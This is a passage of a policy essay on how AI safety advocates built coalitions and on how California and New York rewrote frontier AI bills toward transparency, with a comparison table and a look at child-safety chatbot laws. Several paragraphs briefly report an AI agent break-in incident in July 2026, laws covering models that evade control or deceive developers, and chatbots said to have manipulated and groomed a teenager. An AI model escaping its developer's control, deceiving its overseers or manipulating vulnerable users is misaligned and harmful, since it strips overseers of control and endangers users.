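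Effective altruists were no longer at the centre of the argument, however. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in early December among a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate. The panel included no effective altruists for an opponent to blame.

### Churches

Some religious partners had taken AI safety money, which makes them a harder test. The Future of Life Institute, which is funded largely by a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, set aside up to $1.5 million for religious projects on AI, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Its archive lists sixteen projects, including one by the Gospel Coalition, a large evangelical website, and others by Catholic, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim and Hindu groups. One Latter-day Saint project was to receive $174,000, according to the institute's *Faith Matters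 Foundation* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* gave the funder limited influence. Applicants had to name moral "red lines" that AI must not cross, but each group could choose its own. They could not use the money for lobbying, for candidates or for advocating positions unrelated to AI. They could use it to start new religious organisations, but an organisation started this way would fail the checks on both age and money.

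The Gospel Coalition existed long before the institute's grant and has its own donors. *Give to TGC's AI Initiative* asks them to support the podcast that the institute is also helping to fund, and a reader of that appeal would want to know about the grant. On 16 September 2026, two days after Trump's posts about the AI "hoax", the Christian news outlet WORLD ran the headline *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* (2026). The nonprofit was almost certainly the institute. The word "confirms" is damaging because it suggests that somebody had to ask about the grant.

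Religious leaders have also shown that they can disagree with the people helping them. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter warning against smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that representatives of the Future of Life Institute passed the letter to journalists. The institute had called for a pause in 2023, yet the pastors insisted that America had to win the AI race and that there was "no alternative". In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council*, Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist", which suggests that he was not acting as a front for the institute.

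### National-security conservatives

The pastors' insistence on winning also suggests what AI safety advocates would probably have to give up to ally with national-security conservatives, who worry about China above all and tend to hear any call for a slowdown as a call to lose. The two groups could most naturally agree on restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Hawks want to keep the chips from the Chinese army, and safety advocates may hope that a larger American lead leaves more time for testing. Humans First proposed export controls in October.

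Formal partnerships seem rarer with China hawks than with churches. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, works with a network called AI and Faith to bring religious leaders into AI policy, and *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* names the Future of Life Institute as the funder. But the programme is about religious voices, so it is weak evidence of support from hawks. A hawk who backs chip controls to beat China may also oppose any rule that binds American companies, and the alliance would then end once the export bill was decided.

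### Critics who refuse

Many people on the left want to restrain AI companies but will not work with effective altruists to do it. The best known is Timnit Gebru, who has called EA a dangerous cult. When the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in March 2023, she and her co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" replied that it focused on imaginary dangers. They wanted attention on harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. On this view, warnings about godlike machines also make the companies that sell AI look more impressive.

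In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp give a fuller argument on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve work, but they object to longtermist arithmetic. Suppose ten trillion people might live in the future and a grant cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. By this arithmetic, the grant saves ten million lives, even though the one-in-a-million figure is only a guess. A project that protects a few thousand workers from a discriminatory hiring system can never compete with it, however well the project works. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the two sides can't have a real dialogue while one uses a method designed to override the other.

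This is a good reason not to let longtermists set a shared agenda, but a weaker reason not to support the same bill as them, because people can back an audit rule without agreeing on why it matters. The argument also doesn't apply to advocates like Coxon, who fear a catastrophe this decade.

Refusing to cooperate can also backfire, since a legislator can use the quarrel as an excuse to do nothing. But critics like Gebru have a reputation to protect, and many of them can manage without the coalition. In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). That is about $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what Manifund's thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025, but it doesn't carry the effective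 altruist label.

Some critics of EA join campaigns against advanced AI if the campaigns keep their distance from the movement. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* gives the example of Émile Torres, who has called EA "sort of a cult" and became a prominent supporter of Stop AI, a group that blocks the doors of AI companies. A Stop AI protester had disrupted an EA conference and insulted the audience. ControlAI, which lobbies British politicians, devotes more than 500 words of its strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy. Both groups would do well on the check about quarrels with allies, and a critic who calls them part of Moskovitz's network would have to explain why they attack it.

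### What opponents did with the label

Opponents mostly did not call coalition partners who had taken no AI safety money effective altruists. Brown and O'Brien report that when Cruz withdrew his compromise, before the Senate voted in July 2025, he blamed Newsom, China, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". He didn't mention effective altruists, or the Republican governors and legislators who had fought him. He could not plausibly have called Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Arkansas governor who led the Republican governors' letter, a leftist or an effective altruist.

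The coalition does not deserve credit for all of this. Few politicians were using the label in mid-2025, so Cruz may simply not have thought of it. A better test came in 2026, when opponents did use the label against partners who had a link to the money. David Sacks and The Dossier attacked Humans First. The Gospel Coalition had to confirm a grant. In October Wang grouped advocacy organisations, PACs and philanthropies together as one EA-affiliated network. Opponents usually claimed that someone had bought or recruited the partner, and seldom argued that the partner was wrong about AI.

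Forlini reported in September that some people feared the campaign would undo the common ground forming on AI rules. The fight over preemption, at least, was still going on in early December, with many of the same people on the same sides.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Many of these groups had been working on AI for years before an AI safety organisation approached them. Evangelical leaders drafted a statement of principles on AI in 2018 and 2019. The ERLC, the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, says it paid for two of the meetings with $24,000 from the Charles Koch Foundation, a libertarian funder. Over 70 evangelical leaders signed the statement. Kim (2026), the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, writes in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* that he joined a multifaith coalition that signed its own statement at the Vatican in October 2025.

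The clearest case of allies acting for their own reasons is the fight over the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. State officials defend their power to legislate on any subject, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had Nashville's music industry to consider. Her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025) presented the vote against the moratorium as a victory for children, creators and conservatives. AI safety advocates also opposed the moratorium, and their research and phone calls may have helped, but the 40 attorneys general who objected would very probably have done so without them.

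SB 1047 looks different. A union's interest in deepfakes doesn't by itself lead to a view on testing for catastrophic harm, and the National Organization for Women had even less reason to take one. Somebody very likely asked them to support the bill. Coalitions usually form this way, and asking for support is not the same as paying for it, but it means the advocates' own effort probably mattered more for SB 1047, the case they lost.

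Advocates have an incentive to tell donors that they built the coalition and to tell critics that the partners joined on their own. A reporter who sees both versions will quote them side by side, so the safest account is a plain record of who contacted whom, when, and what the partner already thought.

### The price of partners

Coalition partners want support for their own causes, which can alienate other allies. The White House's proposed trade included federal age verification, so an advocate who helped child-protection groups win it would have lost allies among the free speech groups that object to it. The Future of Life Institute bars recipients from spending its grants on causes unrelated to AI, which keeps its own money out of such disputes, but a church that receives a grant can still spend the rest of its budget on them.

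Coalitions carry reputational risk for both sides. AI safety advocates who work with Amy Kremer must answer for her belief that Trump won in 2020. According to Raw Story, Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First Action, has compared the alliance of conservatives and progressives to the French resistance. Protest groups pose a greater risk. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from someone linked to Stop AI. The group said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. PauseAI had organised a protest with that member the year before, and its American branch had to explain that it didn't work with Stop AI.

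A less obvious drawback of coalitions is that they can obscure what advocates care about most. In 2025, senators heard about children and singers, and much less about the loss of control over AI that many advocates fear most. Opponents already call this a bait-and-switch. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that effective altruists used global poverty to attract recruits whom they meant to lead towards AI risk. She cites a 2011 forum post advising a careers group to talk about lives saved in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction. She also quotes a 2019 guide that urged members to mention several causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel misled. Together, these suggest internal disagreement more than a plan from the start, but the 2011 advice is the kind of evidence a critic of a coalition would look for.

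An advocate who sincerely wants to protect children can still have this problem. If Cruz had offered child-safety groups an exemption that worked, the advocate would have had to explain why that wasn't enough, and would have revealed the real reason at the worst moment. A Future of Life Institute grantee that works with Presbyterian and other Christian congregations avoids the problem by describing its subject from the start as running "from child safety to existential questions".

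## Rewriting bills around transparency

Advocates can have partners and spokespeople ask for a bill, and a sponsor can also change its requirements so that opponents have less to call extreme. Legislators in California and New York did this between 2024 and 2026, starting with a bill that a governor vetoed and ending with two laws.

The sponsors kept much of their language but gave up most of the obligations, which suggests that the outcome owed more to those concessions than to milder wording. Advocates could choose the more flattering explanation, that milder language overcame the effective altruist label.

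### From duties of care to duties to publish

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have told companies how to build and release their most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down completely before they started training it. They would also have had to write a safety protocol and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules, and a court would have decided how much care was reasonable. Most of the big AI companies did not want that uncertainty, which hospitals and carmakers already face.

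SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves most of those judgments to the company. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework", which explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk and how it decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a company over a missing document, a misleading statement or a failure to follow its framework, but not merely for taking a large risk that the framework openly allowed.

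New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on risky releases, much like SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The promised amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article with one focused on transparency and built largely from California's text. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

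### The texts side by side

All four versions apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest projects.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra test for the model | Over $100 million in computing | None | Over $100 million in computing, or over $5 million if trained from a larger model's output | Developed or used in New York |
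| Who has the main duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
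| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown ability and yearly outside audit | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Deadline to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | None | None |
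| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The maximum fines fell sharply. If a company spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, SB 1047 allowed fines of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. For the cheapest models it covered, the limits were about $10 million and $30 million. *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives the same limits for the first version of New York's bill. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its full requirements.

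SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect, because California can fine a company for failing to publish a report even if nobody was in danger. SB 1047 reserved its percentage fines for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The sponsors of New York's bill made two rounds of concessions. An early State Senate print required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and set fines for retaliating against them, but the version that passed had none of these provisions. Hochul's amendment then removed the ban on risky releases. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that this change followed pressure from the technology industry.

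New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Gluck's updated *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, and a register in which large developers must name their main owners. A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by the developers, will run the scheme and can write further rules.

### How the sponsors described their bills

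Sponsors described all three bills as commonsense, including SB 1047, the one that failed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. When Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener spoke of commonsense guardrails. A New York State Senate page describes the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored with Senator Andrew Gounardes and which also passed, as "commonsense safeguards".

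The New York page also uses the industry's own evidence. It cites OpenAI's finding that one of its models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That answers the charge of fringe beliefs well, because the warning comes from the company selling the model. (It doesn't persuade people who think such warnings are a form of advertising.)

The sponsors found it harder to answer questions about who had helped them. In 2024 From the New World, a newsletter by Brian Chau, who ran the Alliance for the Future, reprinted the case against SB 1047 at length. Much of it came from a Pirate Wires article, which said that the Center for AI Safety and Dan Hendrycks had drafted the bill "in all but name", that the centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and that Wiener had worked with effective altruists on housing for years.

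Much of this is accurate. The centre's lobbying arm officially co-sponsored the bill, and EA donors did fund early campaigns to build more housing. But "drafted in all but name" is a stronger claim than From the New World's evidence supports, since a group can sponsor a bill and supply much of its thinking without writing the text.

Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for the centre's lobbying arm, explained that the centre had created it because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. He was open about the relationship and presented Wiener as the one who started it, but he didn't say how much of the bill's text came from the centre, which is what critics wanted to know. Wiener's "commonsense" line doesn't address that either, though it gives people a reason to judge the bill by its contents.

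The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. The first two had also co-sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor, but the people had changed less than the list suggests. Calvin had become Encode's general counsel, and Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had written a survey of catastrophic AI risks with Hendrycks in 2023. Opponents who wanted to repeat the 2024 story in 2025 could therefore use most of the same material.

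Encode, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the RAISE Act. When Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would spend against Bores, he said he was passing the news on to voters because it showed how much the industry feared regulation. That changed the subject from his supporters to his opponents, at least until groups that Anthropic had funded joined in on his side.

### Did the charge weaken?

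The charge of effective altruism seems to have weakened against SB 53 itself. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 attacked the worldview behind that bill. From the New World described effective altruists as "like foreigners in their own country" and quoted an AI researcher who said that such a bill almost seemed like science fiction. A year later the leading complaint about SB 53 was about which government should act. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said that the law had some thoughtful provisions but set a precedent for states to lead on AI instead of Congress. A sponsor can answer that ordinary federalism argument without explaining effective altruism.

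The companies moved as well:

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it three weeks before he signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it, and welcomed parts of it after he signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse it, and called it a positive step after he signed |

Press coverage is harder to judge because nobody seems to have counted how often stories about each bill mentioned effective altruism. Trade reporters may never have cared much about the connection. ASIS International's account of SB 1047 opens with cyberattacks and weapons, and Andrews describes the RAISE negotiations as industry pressure against sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. In 2024 the label appeared mostly in opinion pieces and newsletters, so a fall in its use could just mean that a few writers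 had changed topics.

Supporters of the new laws still faced scrutiny and attacks. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about the group's funders. Two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, David Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", and a month later he attacked Open Philanthropy. Leading the Future kept spending against Bores for months after Hochul removed the parts of his bill that the industry most disliked. Weakening a bill may therefore do much more to protect the bill than the people behind it.

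### What made the difference

Softer wording doesn't seem to explain why the later bills succeeded, because they cover more of the fears that opponents mock than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 never listed loss of control as a separate harm, though it covered crimes by AI systems acting with little human oversight. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and counts a model that deceives its developer among the incidents to report. Its title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is softer, but its definitions include the scenario that opponents dismissed as science fiction.

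The weaker duties probably mattered most, and the RAISE Act is the best evidence. In the second half of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act covered the same subject, with overlapping supporters and nearly identical slogans. SB 53 had no release ban and small fines, and Governor Newsom signed it within weeks. The RAISE Act had a release ban and fines of up to $30 million, and Governor Hochul accepted it only after six months, once it looked like California's. The comparison is imperfect because the two governors are different politicians and Hochul had SB 53 as a model by the time she decided.

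Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises Newsom's objection to the bill as a concern that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. SB 53 still judges models by size, and it adds a test for the developer's revenue. If that concern had been his main objection, he would have had to veto SB 53 too.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise on frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency and incident reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave Wiener "the green light" to put those ideas into SB 53, which until then had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. The legislature's findings cite the report by name.

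Li was an especially useful author because nobody could plausibly present her as part of an EA network. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, and From the New World had listed her among the bill's prominent critics. Her report may have made the EA label harder to attach. But it also recommended much less than SB 1047 had required, so it's impossible to say how much of any effect came from the authors' standing and how much from their modest proposals.

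The industry's interests had shifted too. By 2025 the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53's findings acknowledge, so the law mostly required them to continue and made less careful rivals do the same. The Senate had also just rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which made some kind of state rule likely. That August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of California's, and SB 53 partly does this by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. An opponent could fairly say the law suits big companies, and the charge of regulatory capture is stronger against SB 53 than against SB 1047, which most of those companies fought.

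A sponsor can copy the lighter duties and perhaps find respected sceptics to write a report, but the industry's change of position is mostly outside a sponsor's control. The new wording looks like the least important of these causes.

### "It's the old bill under a milder name"

From the New World made this accusation before SB 53 existed. It claimed that supporters were "trying to frame SB 1047 as an Anthropic-supported bill about bioterrorism" when their real aim was to slow AI research. As evidence, it quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence. The institute had written that many people at other AI safety groups agree with it but in public "say the watered-down version of the message". This admission from an ally is damaging, and a transparency law is what a watered-down version would look like.

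The laws give this suspicion some support. SB 53's findings say that smaller developers may one day pose serious risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered. New York's new office can add reporting duties without a legislative vote. A 2026 Minnesota bill again proposed to forbid any release that "creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so at least some legislators never accepted transparency as the limit.

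The best reply to the charge of a bait-and-switch is that Wiener proposed the strong bill first. A bait-and-switch starts with the mild version and reveals the rest later, but anyone who read SB 53 in 2025 could compare it with SB 1047 and see what he had given up. Returning to the old bill would take another vote, with the same opponents watching. California's department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the powers described in New York's text cover what companies report and publish and don't include banning a model.

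Transparency could also make further rules less likely. If companies report few serious incidents over several years, opponents of regulation will have better evidence against a bill like SB 1047 than they had in 2024.

This reply fails if an advocate pretends to have no further aims. Many supporters want audits or release bans, and some have said so in print. A sponsor can say, "This bill requires disclosure. I'd also support outside audits, and I'll argue for them separately." That gives an opponent one quotation, but denying any further aims would make the sponsor look evasive if an old interview contradicted the denial.

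### "It gives up the part that mattered"

Supporters of SB 1047 have the opposite complaint, that SB 53 is too weak. Under SB 53, a company could publish a framework that accepts a real chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, follow it and stay within the law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law lacks the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. A $1 million fine matters little to a company worth $1 trillion. Because a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

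The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents illustrated this complaint. SB 53 requires a company to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-ins only if the agents had also deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's wider definition covered any model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI disclosed the July incident anyway, but a state can't rely on the next company to do the same.

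SB 53's whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect covered staff who take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the problem. SB 53 doesn't mention public posts like the one Jacob Coxon made on X.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the alternative was a vetoed bill, which protected nobody. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders more reason to believe what companies publish. Its duties add to those in other laws, so people can still bring ordinary negligence claims, and someone harmed by a model could cite the company's own framework against it in court. Even a vague framework is useful to a reporter, who can compare it with a competitor's more specific one.

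That argument justifies signing SB 53, but it is weaker as a reason to be satisfied with it. To get the bill signed, its sponsors dropped the release ban, the outside audit and the large fines, which were the parts that would have stopped a company that was open about its recklessness. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on what the reports reveal. California's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, and New York's isn't due until January 2028.

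### What Congress borrowed in 2026

On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists five original co-sponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

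Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely resembles SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold and the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and it also requires companies to write, publish and follow a framework. Like SB 53, it gives a company 30 days to justify any major change to that framework.

But it also restores some of what California's sponsors had given up. Large developers would need a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in them. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a tougher check by independent organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Loss of control would count as a critical incident even if nobody got hurt, so the July break-ins would be much easier to cover than under SB 53.

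The federal bill also defines a large developer differently, requiring over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on developing AI would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

The licensed organisations would have to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. Opponents of effective altruism often mock this kind of arithmetic, but a bill with Republican sponsors would require it. Obernolte said that the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States ahead in AI. This supports the view that whether a rule is seen as ideological or prudent depends at least as much on who proposes it as on its wording.

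Critics who see transparency as a first step can cite the FRONTIER Act as evidence, since it brought back audits within a year of SB 53. The bill should also reassure them, because it lets the official in charge raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Without a new law, the rules could come to cover fewer companies but not more.

In exchange for these stronger duties, states would lose some of their power to make their own rules. In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards that avoid a patchwork of state rules, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years. Advocates who support the federal bill to get audits back may have to explain to allies in Sacramento and Albany why they were willing to give up SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

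The bill also bears on the funding dispute, because an organisation that wanted a licence to check AI companies would have to report where its money comes from and prove its independence from the AI industry. These requirements would be awkward for a group that relies on gifts from Anthropic's staff. The bill's conditions for the licensing rules don't mention philanthropic funders, so an evaluator that depends on Coefficient Giving could probably qualify if it disclosed that funding.

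## Leading with child safety

Even a bill that only makes AI companies publish documents depends on legislators worrying about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, while a bill about children and chatbots can point to children who have died. Megan Garcia testified that her son, Sewell Setzer, spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", K-12 Dive reports. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana, who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

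AI safety advocates can support child safety bills because they want to protect children or because child safety is a better opening argument than extinction risk, but their opponents rarely believe that protecting children is the reason.

### Why the label fits badly

Effective altruists would be unlikely to choose online child safety as a cause. They look for large problems that others neglect, and this is one of the least neglected subjects in American politics. Most of the children in these cases also live in a rich country, where a donor's money does less good. An opponent can't plausibly call child safety an effective altruist idea, and has to argue that effective altruists have borrowed it.

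Child safety also has support from organisations whose interest in it can be explained without AI safety funding. The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, for anyone under 18. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, from Senator Hawley's office, lists among the bill's backers a charity for victims of sexual violence, the National Parents Union and the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group.

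Both parties have a record on child safety too. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a children's online safety package by a wide margin, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators thought it too weak, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals, which also covered chatbots.

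These bills attract serious opposition, but on grounds other than effective altruism. The digital rights group EFF argues that the GUARD Act would make chatbots verify every user's age, subjecting adults as well as children to surveillance and censorship. The technology think tank ITIF objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the act would override parents and deny children useful tutors and coaches. An advocate who leads with child safety may be criticized less for effective altruist causes such as shrimp welfare and more for digital identity checks.

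### Four measures and who began them

| Measure | Who began it | Part played by AI safety groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal) | Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Absent from the supporters Hawley named | Passed committee in April 2026; awaiting a full Senate vote in June |
| SB 243 (California) | Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator | Did not lead it | Became law in October 2025 |
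| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (California ballot measure) | Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and OpenAI | Encode opposed it | OpenAI dropped the ballot campaign in February 2026 |
| AI Bill of Rights (Florida) | Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican | Humans First joined the campaign | Passed the state senate; the house speaker refused a vote |

Senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with bereaved parents standing beside them. The bill would make chatbots disclose that they aren't human, and create crimes for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual content from minors (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Parents were watching again when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect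 Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Hawley's list of supporters ends with "and more", so an AI safety group may have helped without being named, but nobody could say that one started the bill.

SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Garcia was its most prominent public supporter. Newsom signed it but vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the stricter bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

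Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival measure, which CalMatters (2026) found largely repeated existing law. The two organizations merged their measures on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined text, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependency and give parents controls. Voter-approved measures are hard to change, and a critic told LAist that any stronger rule would later need a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

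Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, California's bills on catastrophic risk. When OpenAI gave up on putting its measure on the ballot in February, Encode and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision and said that "industry" should not write its own rules on protecting children (Fairplay, 2026). In March the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

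California's legislators acted without a ballot measure, and in September 2026 Newsom signed a set of bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Politicians, a children's advocacy group and a company started the four measures in the table, and AI safety groups got involved later or not at all.

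### On the merits, in one bill, or as cover

A useful test of motive is whether an advocate would still want the child-safety bill if it did nothing about other AI risks. Encode seems to pass. It had nothing obvious to gain on catastrophic risk from fighting a measure about companion chatbots, and it sided with a children's group against a company. The case of Humans First is less clear. Kremer led a delegation to the Florida speaker's office to demand a vote on the AI Bill of Rights, and her group's publicity often raises worries about children. But the Center for AI Safety staff who set up the group had other priorities, and the bill's popularity with conservatives may have given the group another reason to support it.

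Legislators can also put child protection and catastrophic risk into one bill, as Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, did in Utah in early 2026. House Bill 286 would have made the largest AI developers publish and follow both a public safety plan and a child protection plan. Combining the two is transparent, since anyone can read both parts of the bill, and it makes voting against the bill more awkward. The White House still told Utah legislators in February that it opposed the bill outright.

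Hawley and Blumenthal put child safety and broader AI risks in separate bills. A month before the GUARD Act, their children's bill, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most advanced systems for government tests, including tests for loss of control. A senator can support one bill and reject the other, and nobody can call the children's bill a way to pass the other one. The drawback is that the popular bill may pass without the other. Combining them doesn't remove that risk, because negotiators can still cut the unpopular half, as Cruz nearly did with the exemptions in his moratorium on state laws.

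The clearest documented case of child safety as cover involves a company, OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays a *San Francisco Standard* investigation which found that people in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose names the campaign was using, had not known that OpenAI was funding it. The leader of one non-profit described "a very grimy feeling". The information was public, since OpenAI had announced its support for the measure in January and its *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing, lists the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". Critics infer that OpenAI's motive was to get weak rules and fewer lawsuits, but Common Sense Media wrote the text, which counts somewhat against that theory.

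Google is working on chatbot bills more directly. McQue reports that it is helping write state safety laws while pressing for loopholes, and that technology companies want wording that would exempt some of their main products. An advocate accused of using children as cover can fairly point to these cases, but they don't show that the accusation is false.

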